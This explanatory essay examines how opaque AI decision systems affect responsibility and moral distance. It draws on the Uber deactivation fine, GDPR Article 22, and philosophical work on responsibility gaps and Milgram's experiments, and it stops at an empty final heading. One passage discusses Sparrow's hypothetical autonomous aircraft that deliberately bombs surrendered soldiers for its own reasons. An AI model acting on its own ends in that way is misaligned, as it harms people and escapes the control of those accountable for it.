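# Opaque AI decisions and the gap between a decision and the people accountable for it

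## What an opaque AI decision is, and which gap is meant

An AI-mediated decision is a decision about a person that an AI system makes, or shapes through a score or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, welfare offices to pick out claims for investigation, and employers and online platforms to rank, schedule and suspend workers. The decision is opaque when the people who use the system, oversee it or are affected by its results cannot follow how the system reached the decision. Philosophers have argued for some twenty years over whether such opacity opens an ethical gap between a decision and the people accountable for it. The word "gap" has two different meanings in that argument, and both can apply to a recent case against the ride-hailing company Uber.

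### The Uber case

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 because the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involved. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to the national regulator (CNIL) through the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme. It passed to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there.

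Drivers could be deactivated for suspected fraud or for low customer ratings. Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for needless detours that inflated a fare or for accepting trips they did not mean to complete. A low rating led first to a temporary block and, if the ratings stayed low, to a permanent one. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated all of these as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are this large, and that drivers had lost their income from one moment to the next.

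Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 across Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports a weaker denial, that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would concede that it once did. The fraud suspensions ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to a spokesperson cited in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

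Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had given a final decision, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary dated 4 November, mentions the appeal but no ruling. The authority's conclusion is therefore a regulator's finding on a point of fact that Uber denies, and the fine may not stand. An analysis cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the same law had been annulled or were under challenge.

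### What the law forbids

That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing one's earnings clearly qualifies, and a refusal of credit or the rejection of a job application usually would too.

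GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out three exceptions. An organisation may leave such a decision to a machine if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health data.

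Uber may still score its drivers and deactivate them, as PPC Land points out, but outside the exceptions it may not let the score remove a driver without human involvement. Because the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to escape it by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software proposed, but lawyers doubt that this works. According to the National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be enough. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the Dutch authority's position that a human review must be able to change the outcome. It traces that reasoning to a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice concerning SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, under which describing a system as an aid to human decision-makers is not enough.

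The article may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the idea.

Article 22 applies to automated decisions whether or not they are opaque. A company could publish its deactivation rule and still break the article if no person looked at the cases. The GDPR addresses opacity through its information duties, which require a company that automates such decisions to give people meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. How far this information can help depends on why the system is opaque.

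### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The simplest is secrecy. A company or government agency hides how its system works, perhaps to protect a trade secret, stop people from gaming the system, or avoid scrutiny. Another source is lack of technical skill. Reading and writing code is a specialist skill, and most of the people a system affects, along with many of the managers who buy it, could not understand the program even if they saw it.

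Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends largely on its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit past examples. It often works in high dimensions, meaning it combines a great many inputs at once. One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would tell an 8 from a 3 by looking for closed loops. The network's internal units do not divide the task that way, so someone who inspects them finds patterns of weights but nothing that corresponds to a loop or a stroke.

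Two invented rules show how wide the difference can be. Suppose a platform deactivates any driver whose average rating over the last 100 trips falls below 4.5. A driver at 4.4 knows why the account closed and what would have kept it open, and can argue that the rule is unfair or that three of the ratings were malicious. Now suppose the platform instead uses a model with 300 inputs, including ratings, routes, times of day and cancellations. Those inputs form 44,850 pairs, and the model may treat a late-night cancellation differently depending on any of the other inputs. An engineer can recompute the score exactly, or change one input and see how the score changes, but doing so may not produce a reason that the driver or a judge could assess.

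A company can remedy secrecy by disclosing more, or by opening its system to an auditor if publication would help cheats. If the problem is a lack of skill, disclosure is not enough, because somebody must be able to read what the company discloses. Training helps, as do experts who act for the people affected. The mismatch remains even when a competent reader has full disclosure, including the model's parameters. A developer may respond by building a simpler model, or by using a separate method to generate an account of the result afterwards (a post-hoc explanation).

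In the Uber case, drivers seem to have been unable to see much of the decision simply because Uber did not disclose it. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) describes accounts closing when a rating fell below a threshold, and says that drivers did not know a machine had made the decision. A rating threshold can be as simple as the 4.5 in the example, and a two-sentence letter would explain it. The fraud checks may not have been that simple. Inferring that a driver accepted a trip without meaning to complete it takes more than comparing a number with a cut-off, and Uber does use machine learning to detect fraud, according to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda*. But Key4biz is describing the platform in general, not the software behind the fine. The legal finding did not depend on how complex the software was, since it rested on the lack of human involvement and the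 drivers' lost income. The National Law Review notes that the decision leaves open whether Uber's software counts as an "AI system" under the EU's separate AI Act. The case is good evidence of what can happen when nobody reviews a decision, but it does not by itself show how complex models affect accountability.

### What it takes to be responsible

Philosophers usually attach two conditions to moral responsibility. Both go back to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A manager who installs an AI system without asking how often it is wrong therefore cannot plead ignorance of its errors if asking was part of the job and someone could have answered.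 The plea is much stronger if nobody could have found out. Opacity affects the epistemic condition most directly, but it can also weaken control, because it is hard to steer a system whose behaviour one cannot predict.

Being responsible can also mean more than one thing:

- Answerability is being the person who can properly be asked to give reasons for a decision.
- Culpability is deserving blame for a harm.
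- A duty to repair is an obligation to put the harm right, by paying compensation or by reversing the decision.

These often fall on the same person, but they need not. A parent whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may owe an explanation and a new pane without deserving blame. The conditions apply most strictly to culpability, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither know nor prevent. Asking them to explain or to pay can be fair on much weaker grounds.

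The aftermath of the Uber decision shows how the three differ. The fine comes close to a finding of culpability, since the authority spoke of serious infringements. It does not compensate the drivers, and the founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them seek data about the decisions, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation. Drivers lacked answerability on the day their accounts were blocked, because there was no person who had considered the case and could tell them why.

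### The two gaps

A responsibility gap exists when someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias made the idea central to the debate in 2004 with an argument about machines that learn. Moral distance is a separation between a decider and the people affected that weakens the decider's moral concern for them. It can exist even when everyone agrees on who is responsible.

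On the authority's version of events, a driver could lose an Uber account after a run of poor ratings without anyone judging that this particular driver should go. The passengers who gave three stars were only rating a ride, the engineers built the threshold they were asked to build, and the manager who approved it had never heard of the driver. No one can therefore give reasons for such a judgement. But somebody chose to have a threshold, where to set it and to leave out the human check, and it was easy to foresee that some drivers would fall below the line for bad reasons. Uber also had control over the practice, as it showed by dropping it. At the level of the policy, then, at least the company seems to meet both conditions for responsibility. The remaining gap is that no one is answerable for the individual case, which is narrower than having no one to blame, and Uber could have closed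 it by assigning a person to review the case.

The same facts raise a different worry when read as a case of moral distance. Uber does answer for its software, since it has a spokesperson, replied to the regulator and is defending itself on appeal. The worry is how the people who do the answering see the drivers. Uber argues that the fine is excessive because only 126 people lost their accounts over ratings in one year. That is a legitimate point about the size of a penalty and does not prove indifference, but it treats the drivers as a quantity, while Verdier's statement describes what happened to each of them. Establishing moral distance would require evidence that the people who set the threshold gave the drivers' interests less weight because they never had to meet them or read their files. The authority found that this contact was missing, but its finding does not show whether concern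 was weaker as a result.

The two gaps can occur separately, so closing one may not close the other. If Uber named a director to answer for every deactivation in Europe, it would be clear whom to ask, but the director might never read a driver's file. A loan officer at a small bank can be in the opposite position. The officer meets the applicant and sees how a refusal would affect them, but cannot explain or change the score on the screen.

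## The view that opaque AI leaves no one responsible

Somebody at Uber picked the rating threshold and could foresee roughly which drivers would fall below it. Some philosophers think nobody is in that position once a machine learns its own rules. They consider it unfair to hold the people who built, sold or switched on such a machine responsible for a particular harm it causes.

### The argument from learning machines

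Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual sets out what a device will do in normal use. As long as the device does that, the operator is responsible, having known what they were switching on. If it does something else, it is faulty and the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to its maker. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

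1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that no one wrote, and it goes on changing them after it leaves the factory.
3. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular action of the machine. Nor can the operator, since no manual can list what the machine will do.
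4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for that action.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best possible, but it cannot prove what the lift will do on a given morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its errors are part of how it works rather than a defect that somebody left in.

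Opacity supports only part of this argument. Matthias calls neural networks black boxes because a developer can only feed in test cases and watch the output. This makes a network's behavior harder to predict, but if an agency trains a network once and then freezes it, the developer can run ten thousand test cases before launch, and the results will still describe the network afterwards. If the network keeps learning in use, it is no longer the network that passed the tests, so the results may no longer describe it. The claim about control rests mostly on autonomy. Some machines act too fast or too far away for anyone to step in, and that could be true even of a machine whose program everyone can read.

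A benefit claim does not need an answer in milliseconds, so the need for speed rarely keeps people out of the decision. Matthias also includes cases where supervision is possible but too expensive, which fit a welfare office better. But an office that declines to pay for supervision has control that it chose not to use. If its software also does not change after deployment, the argument that no one is responsible depends on opacity alone.

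Another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available, is closer to an administrative decision. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, provided that the program's limits were clear beforehand. But the programmer knew there would be false alarms and preferred them to missed cancers. If he escapes blame, it is because he chose well, not because he was unable to know.

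### Programmer, commander and machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar result by elimination. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does not malfunction, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and rejects each candidate:

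- The programmer built a system that was meant to choose for itself, so its choices are not the programmer's.
- The commander sent the aircraft into action but did not control what it chose. The more autonomous it is, the less fair it becomes to blame the commander.
- The machine is not a suitable candidate because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

This view rests on a principle about autonomy. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts on ends of its own, nobody else is responsible for what it does.

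Matthias wanted morality and law to adapt to learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. In a just war, he argues, someone must be responsible for each death. Respect for the enemy requires it, and families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that wars produce accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this the typical case. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop that requirement because battles will become too fast for it.

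The argument by elimination does not transfer easily to loans and benefits, because it requires the machine to be far more than opaque. Sparrow's aircraft has something like beliefs and values. A credit-scoring model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and however hard it is to read, it has no goals of its own that could replace the bank's. The families' claim to an answer does carry over. Someone who is refused a benefit has the same kind of claim, though a less serious one.

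### The wish to punish someone

The law can provide some of what people want after a harm without finding anyone at fault. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for the damage its product causes even if it took every care. A public insurance fund could also pay the victims. The legal scholar John Danaher accepts that such schemes could solve the problem of compensation. His concern in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) is with punishment.

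People who are harmed tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer. Danaher cites experiments in which people base punishment on what the offender deserves rather than on what would deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that culpability requires, and their designers will often not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this a retribution gap.

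He grants that a strict retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, has no complaint here, since no deserving person goes unpunished. The danger is that people who want to punish someone and can't may do something harmful instead, such as finding a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by trying to discredit the intuitions behind the wish to punish. If that succeeds, people have less reason to mind when there is no one to punish. Whether or not it succeeds, the retribution gap is a smaller problem than it first appears, because it concerns only punishment and leaves open whether anyone must explain the harm or put it right.

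### Four gaps in one refused claim

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate had conflated several such problems. It distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A hypothetical case shows how these differ. A woman loses her job and applies for housing benefit. The welfare office uses a private vendor's software to score each claim for the likelihood that the applicant is hiding income. Her claim wrongly scores high because a payroll database still lists her old job, and a caseworker refuses it.

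There is a culpability gap if this was an avoidable wrong and yet everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The caseworker relied on a tool that her managers told her to use, and the vendor could not have known about this one record. Matthias described this gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created it, since bureaucracies and corporations were producing it long before.

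They use "moral accountability" for the ordinary expectation that people can answer each other's "why" questions, which is close to answerability. The claimant asks the caseworker why she believes there is hidden income, but the caseworker has only a score and no belief about it. This gap would remain even if the refusal had been correct. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain to a patient how a diagnostic system reached its result.

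Public accountability is the duty of officials to justify their actions to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question and judge them. If a parliamentary committee asks why the software flags so many people who have just lost work, the office may be unable to say, because the vendor treats the model as a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into how discretion moved from caseworkers, who met the claimants, to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. They also cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which private contractors could not or would not explain the errors of welfare systems in some American states.

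Active responsibility is the obligation to prevent harm. The developers may think that they are responsible only for accuracy and that the welfare office is responsible for wrongful refusals. The caseworker may know that she should check the payroll record, but lack the training to question a score or the nerve to overrule it in front of her manager. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count both as failures of active responsibility, because the developers do not see their obligation and the caseworker cannot act on hers.

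The gaps need different remedies. A clear letter would answer the claimant's question but would not change how the developers see their job. Back payment would compensate her for her loss but give the committee no information. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find more gaps than Matthias did, but they do not share his pessimism. They call his position "fatalism" and believe that designing systems for meaningful human control can help with all four gaps.

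### Many hands

The culpability gap in this case owes a good deal to what political theorists call the problem of many hands: when many people each contribute a part, it is hard to find who is responsible for the whole. Several organisations stand behind the refusal, and each might hold a different piece of the relevant knowledge:

- The data supplier knows that payroll records run three months late, but not that anyone uses them to judge benefit claims.
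- The developer knows that the model gives great weight to current employment, and assumes that the records are up to date.
- The vendor knows that all the trial customers were tax offices, whose cases mostly concerned people in steady work.
- The welfare office knows that most applicants have just lost a job, but knows none of the rest.

Anyone with all four facts could easily have predicted that the software would accuse newly unemployed people of hiding income, but nobody did. One well-run meeting would have corrected this ignorance, so it differs from the kind Matthias had in mind. It is no excuse if somebody had a duty to put the facts together. But if no law or contract gave anyone that duty, each organisation can truthfully say that it did its own part.

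Opacity makes the problem worse after the event. If the software applied readable rules, an investigator could trace the refusal to the out-of-date record. With an opaque model, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the record, the weighting or some other input caused the refusal, and each organisation can blame another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people have less reason to take care when they can avoid blame more easily.

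Danaher adds that in a large team, no member controls the final product, so each deserves only a little blame, and the total may fall short of the gravity of the harm. This assumes that blame is divided among the people involved, which is not always true. Two burglars who carry a safe out together are each fully guilty of the burglary.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Whether responsibility comes in portions matters a great deal to a preprint from April 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of machine autonomy no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. Their theorem is about "human-agent collectives", groups of people and AI agents whose actions influence one another. They divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which can go to people or to AI agents, and lay down four axioms:

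- Attributability: an agent may have a share only if its action made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability Bound: an agent's share may not exceed the probability of the outcome, given the agent's action and what it knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one agent's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. For each AI agent in such a loop, the authors multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest of these products Λ. The authors argue that no member of the loop can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has n members, the Foreseeability Bound then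 limits their combined shares to n(1 − Λ), while Completeness requires the total to be 1. Both cannot hold if

Λ > 1 − 1/n.

For a loop of three members, the threshold for Λ is about 0.667. At Λ = 0.7, each member can have at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. According to the paper, better audits cannot change this, and more transparency helps only by making the machine less independent.

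The theorem does not cover the housing-benefit case. The software produces a score and a caseworker acts on it, but nothing flows back to the software while the decision is being made, and Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt such one-way systems at any level of autonomy. They also do not show that real systems cross the theorem's threshold. Their tests use 3,000 computer-generated collectives, and they say these check only that the model is consistent. Their three worked examples, in medicine, financial trading and government, all fall below the threshold, and the trading system crosses it only after they raise its autonomy.

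A defender of accountability has good reason to reject two of the axioms. Suppose a mechanic knowingly skips a brake check, believing there is a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, and a crash follows. The Foreseeability Bound limits his responsibility to 1%, but Completeness assigns him all of it if nobody else contributed. So these axioms conflict even when no AI is involved. The problem is capping responsibility at the foreseen probability. In ordinary judgements of recklessness, a small probability can be enough for full blame if the harm is grave and the precaution was easy.

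Completeness is doubtful because, if two people can each be wholly responsible, as the burglars illustrate, their shares need not add up to 1. The paper itself mentions joint and several liability, a legal doctrine that lets a court hold each of several defendants liable for an entire harm. It also concedes that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

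The proof also has a problem. The limit of 1 − Λ assumes that someone who cannot follow the AI agents cannot foresee the outcome, but some outcomes are likely anyway. If a loop refuses nine claims in ten, everyone in it can expect a refusal with 90% confidence, yet at Λ = 0.7 the formula would cap that confidence at 30%. An inequality in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final bound leaves it out. The preprint makes the assumptions behind a responsibility gap unusually explicit but gives little reason to believe the gap is unavoidable.

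### Does failing to predict a result excuse it?

The careless mechanic is also a problem for Matthias, who argues that makers are not responsible for a particular result if they could not predict it. People are often responsible for results that they could not have predicted individually. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible even though he did not know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone. Suppose a welfare office finds in testing that its software wrongly refuses 3% of claims, and then uses it on 100,000 claims. The office should expect about 3,000 wrongful refusals, though it cannot name the people affected. If an easy check would have prevented half of these refusals, the office took an unjustified risk with all of these people, and never having heard of the woman in the example is no defence.

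In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a maker can predict a learning machine statistically, but replies that a statistic "is not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and so does not help to settle who is responsible. That standard is too high, since surgeons and bridge builders have no guarantee against errors either, and people still hold them responsible for taking bad risks. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warning of their dangers, but calls this "a different point". For a welfare office the two points are nearly the same, because its decision to use the software exposed the claimants to the software's errors.

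The defenders' best reply is to accept all this and consider an office that was careful. Danaher rejects the proposal that building any highly autonomous machine that could do harm is itself reckless or grossly negligent. He argues that people do not treat other useful devices that way, and that it would be unfair to designers if they really could not reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour. If the office tested the software thoroughly, found that it wrongly refused fewer people than caseworkers had, and offered quick appeals, then the risk was worth taking and nobody is culpable for taking it, even though the woman lost her rent money through a mistake.

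Opacity strengthens the defenders' case here. The figure of 3% comes from test cases that resemble past claims. Since nobody can read the model, nobody can list the kinds of claim on which it will fail. It may fail nearly every time on a new kind, such as claims from people who earn through an app that did not exist when the developers gathered their data. If the software also learns in use, the 3% was measured on an earlier version of the model. Danaher, drawing on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, describes a similar difficulty in law, where negligence often requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Still, an office that knows it cannot list the software's weak points is at fault if it goes ahead without watching for unusual clusters of refusals. It can plead that it could not have foreseen a failure only if it did watch for them.

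A blameless error leaves a responsibility gap only if someone should be responsible for it. Matthias himself says that if a remotely driven Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Philosophers who deny that AI creates a gap would put the careful office's mistakes in the same class. The defenders can answer that a refusal is different because a public office decides it about a particular person and owes that person its reasons. This is a good answer, but it supports a demand for answerability and repair, not for blame. An office that is not at fault can still meet that demand, as long as someone there can find out why the claim failed and has the power to reverse the decision.

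## The view that AI puts moral distance between deciders and the people affected

An office can make someone accountable for every refused claim and still have nobody who thinks about the claimants as people. In *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023) argue that AI makes this more likely. They say that people behave worse towards those they do not see, and that AI removes face-to-face meetings from decisions and makes the process harder for the people in charge to follow. They draw on Zygmunt Bauman's sociology of the Holocaust, Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience and Mark Coeckelbergh's work on drones.

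### Bauman on bureaucracy

In the introduction to *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), Zygmunt Bauman asks how ordinary people came to take part in mass murder. Historians had found few sadists among the perpetrators, so Bauman looks for an answer in the way modern organisations divide and direct work. He cites the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who held that inhibitions against atrocity wear away when someone in authority orders the violence, when rules and fixed roles make it routine, and when ideology dehumanises the victims.

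Any large office has orders and routines. An official takes pride in carrying out instructions well, even those he thinks wrong, because his superior is responsible for them. Discipline then replaces conscience. Bauman's example is Otto Ohlendorf, the commander of an SS killing unit, who at his trial called himself "a cog in a relatively low position of a great machine".

Bauman claims that bureaucracy's rules of efficiency contain nothing to prevent genocide, not that bureaucracy must end in it. Palmer and Brzeziński note in their *Editors introduction* to a volume of essays on Bauman's book that several contributors think later research has in some senses outstripped it. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's argument depends only on the mechanism Bauman describes, not on his history, and that mechanism could also operate in a welfare office. They quote his remark that a bureaucracy measures success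 in terms that "would not distinguish between one human object and another".

### Milgram's experiments on distance

Bauman also relied on the experiments that Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. A scientist told a volunteer, the "teacher", to give another person an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The "learner" was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied how near the learner was, with 40 volunteers in each version. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give these counts:

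| Position of the learner | Volunteers who went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Same room, with the volunteer holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |

Bauman concluded that it is hard to harm a person we touch, easier if we only see them, easier still if we only hear them, and quite easy if we neither see nor hear them. The figures follow that order, but hearing the learner changed the result by only one volunteer. The large drop came when the learner was in the same room.

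Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that obedience fell as the learner got closer, even after accounting for other differences between the versions. Only 3 of 20 volunteers went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative. When the volunteer only read out the test words and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 went to the end. Distance from the authority had the opposite effect. When the scientist left and told the volunteer to carry on alone, only 9 of 40 went to the end.

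Obedience was high among volunteers who could not see the learner, but Milgram (1963) also reported sweating, trembling and stuttering among them. Some were plainly distressed and continued even though they believed they were hurting someone. The experiments show that distance changes what people do, but this distress makes them weaker evidence that distance works by reducing concern.

Many volunteers may also have suspected that the shocks were fake. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, and found that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that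 believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the scientist. If volunteers found it easier to disbelieve a learner behind a wall than one in the room, doubt may explain part of the effect of distance. Haslam and colleagues add that the scientist often departed from the published script, pressing volunteers harder than it allowed.

Milgram ran the versions of his experiment separately and compared them afterwards, a weakness that a newer experiment addresses. The psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 57 of 80 people (71%) obeyed to the end with the learner in the room, and 70 of 80 (88%) with the learner elsewhere. The effect of distance thus appears under random assignment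 too, though most people obeyed either way.

Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's volunteers obeyed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) defends Milgram's own explanation, that they saw themselves as instruments of the scientist, against rival accounts. One is that they identified with the scientific purpose, and another is that they dreaded a confrontation. If dread of confrontation is the main cause, moving a caseworker closer to claimants may help less than letting her overrule an AI's score without having to face her manager.

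### Drones

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin draw on Coeckelbergh's 2013 article on remote warfare for the idea that a technology can bridge physical distance while creating moral distance. A drone lets a pilot reach an opponent from far away, but the pilot no longer sees the face of a vulnerable person, which might have made him hesitate. Coeckelbergh treats this as a problem of knowledge as well as feeling, because the pilot does not fully know what his action will do and the technology changes how he perceives the person on the ground.

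The comparison with loans and benefits needs some care because a screen does not always make the person on it seem less real. A drone's camera, for example, can let a pilot watch one man and his family for days. The effect depends largely on what the screen shows. A loan officer's software typically displays income and payment history, but the bank could choose to add the applicant's own account of a missed payment.

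### Distance in space, time and culture

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin divide moral distance into two families. They call one proximity distance, which can be physical, temporal or cultural.

Physical distance is the absence of face-to-face dealings. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin's example is Amazon, which used software to rate its delivery drivers and dismiss them by email, according to press reports from 2021. One dismissed driver was an Army veteran who said he had done nothing wrong. Another, a mother in financial trouble during the pandemic, had earlier been told through the company's app that she was doing a "great" job. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin point out that a human manager might once have driven a van and would know what the numbers meant on a particular route. The manager would also have to speak to the driver before the dismissal. In this example, contact supplies facts that are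 missing from the data and obliges someone to face the person who will lose the income.

Temporal distance is the time between an act and its consequences. People tend to discount harms far in the future, and a developer may finish a model long before anyone uses it. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin add that a model can change as it takes in new data. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016 and was posting offensive messages within hours. A few hours is hardly long enough to make people care less, so Tay better illustrates Matthias's problem, that the makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.

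Cultural distance arises when people design a system in one society and use it in another. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give the example of a university that converts foreign grades to its own scale. In Spain, they say, only one student in twenty can receive the highest grade, so a Spanish applicant who came eighth in a class of 100 would have the second-highest. In a country where the best 20 students in such a class get the highest grade, an applicant who came eighth would have it. A conversion that treats the two countries' highest grades as equal would rank the Spanish applicant lower for the same performance.

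This is unfair, but it need not come from weak concern. Cultural distance, as the example presents it, is mostly a lack of information. A kind and attentive admissions officer who knew nothing about Spanish grading would make the same mistake, while an indifferent one with a good reference book would avoid it.

### Distance inside an organisation

The other family is bureaucratic distance, which Villegas-Galaviz and Martin trace to hierarchy, complex processes and what they call principlism.

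Hierarchy creates distance because people hand over responsibility to whoever gives the orders. In an AI company, managers may press developers to put the firm's interests ahead of a code of ethics that the developers accept. The software can also become an authority when staff defer to its results. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin describe this deference as complete in the Amazon case, where the software even sent the dismissal notice and drivers got no warning that would have let them appeal before losing the work.

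Complex processes bring back the problem of many hands, in which each person contributes a small part and so thinks less about the ethics of the whole. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin treat opacity as part of this complexity. Not understanding how the program reaches its decisions puts a manager at Amazon, or an official at the university, at a greater moral distance from the person affected.

Principlism is blind attachment to rules or ethical guidelines. University officials who take equality seriously may judge every applicant by the same variables, and so disadvantage a student whose grades fell while she looked after a sick parent. Their commitment to fairness makes the moral distance between them and the student hard for them to notice.

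### How moral distance differs from moral disengagement

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin distinguish moral distance from moral disengagement, an idea they take from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Morally disengaged people have convinced themselves that they are doing no harm or that ethical principles do not apply to them. Moral distance is an actual separation that keeps people from fully grasping the moral situation. For example, Anna, a manager at a delivery company, never hears what happens to the drivers its software dismisses. Ben, another manager there, reads the drivers' letters but tells himself that the ratings dismissed them and he did not. Reading the letters might change Anna's mind, but more information is unlikely to change Ben's.

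The two can be hard to separate in practice. Ben's excuse closely resembles handing over responsibility, which Villegas-Galaviz and Martin class as a form of distance under hierarchy. Milgram's volunteers present a similar difficulty. Dolan mentions a study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the experiment, in which most of the obedient volunteers justified themselves by saying they had not believed the learner was in real pain. Their words alone don't show whether they had correctly seen through the deception or invented the excuse afterwards, which would be a typical case of disengagement.

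### What opacity adds to distance

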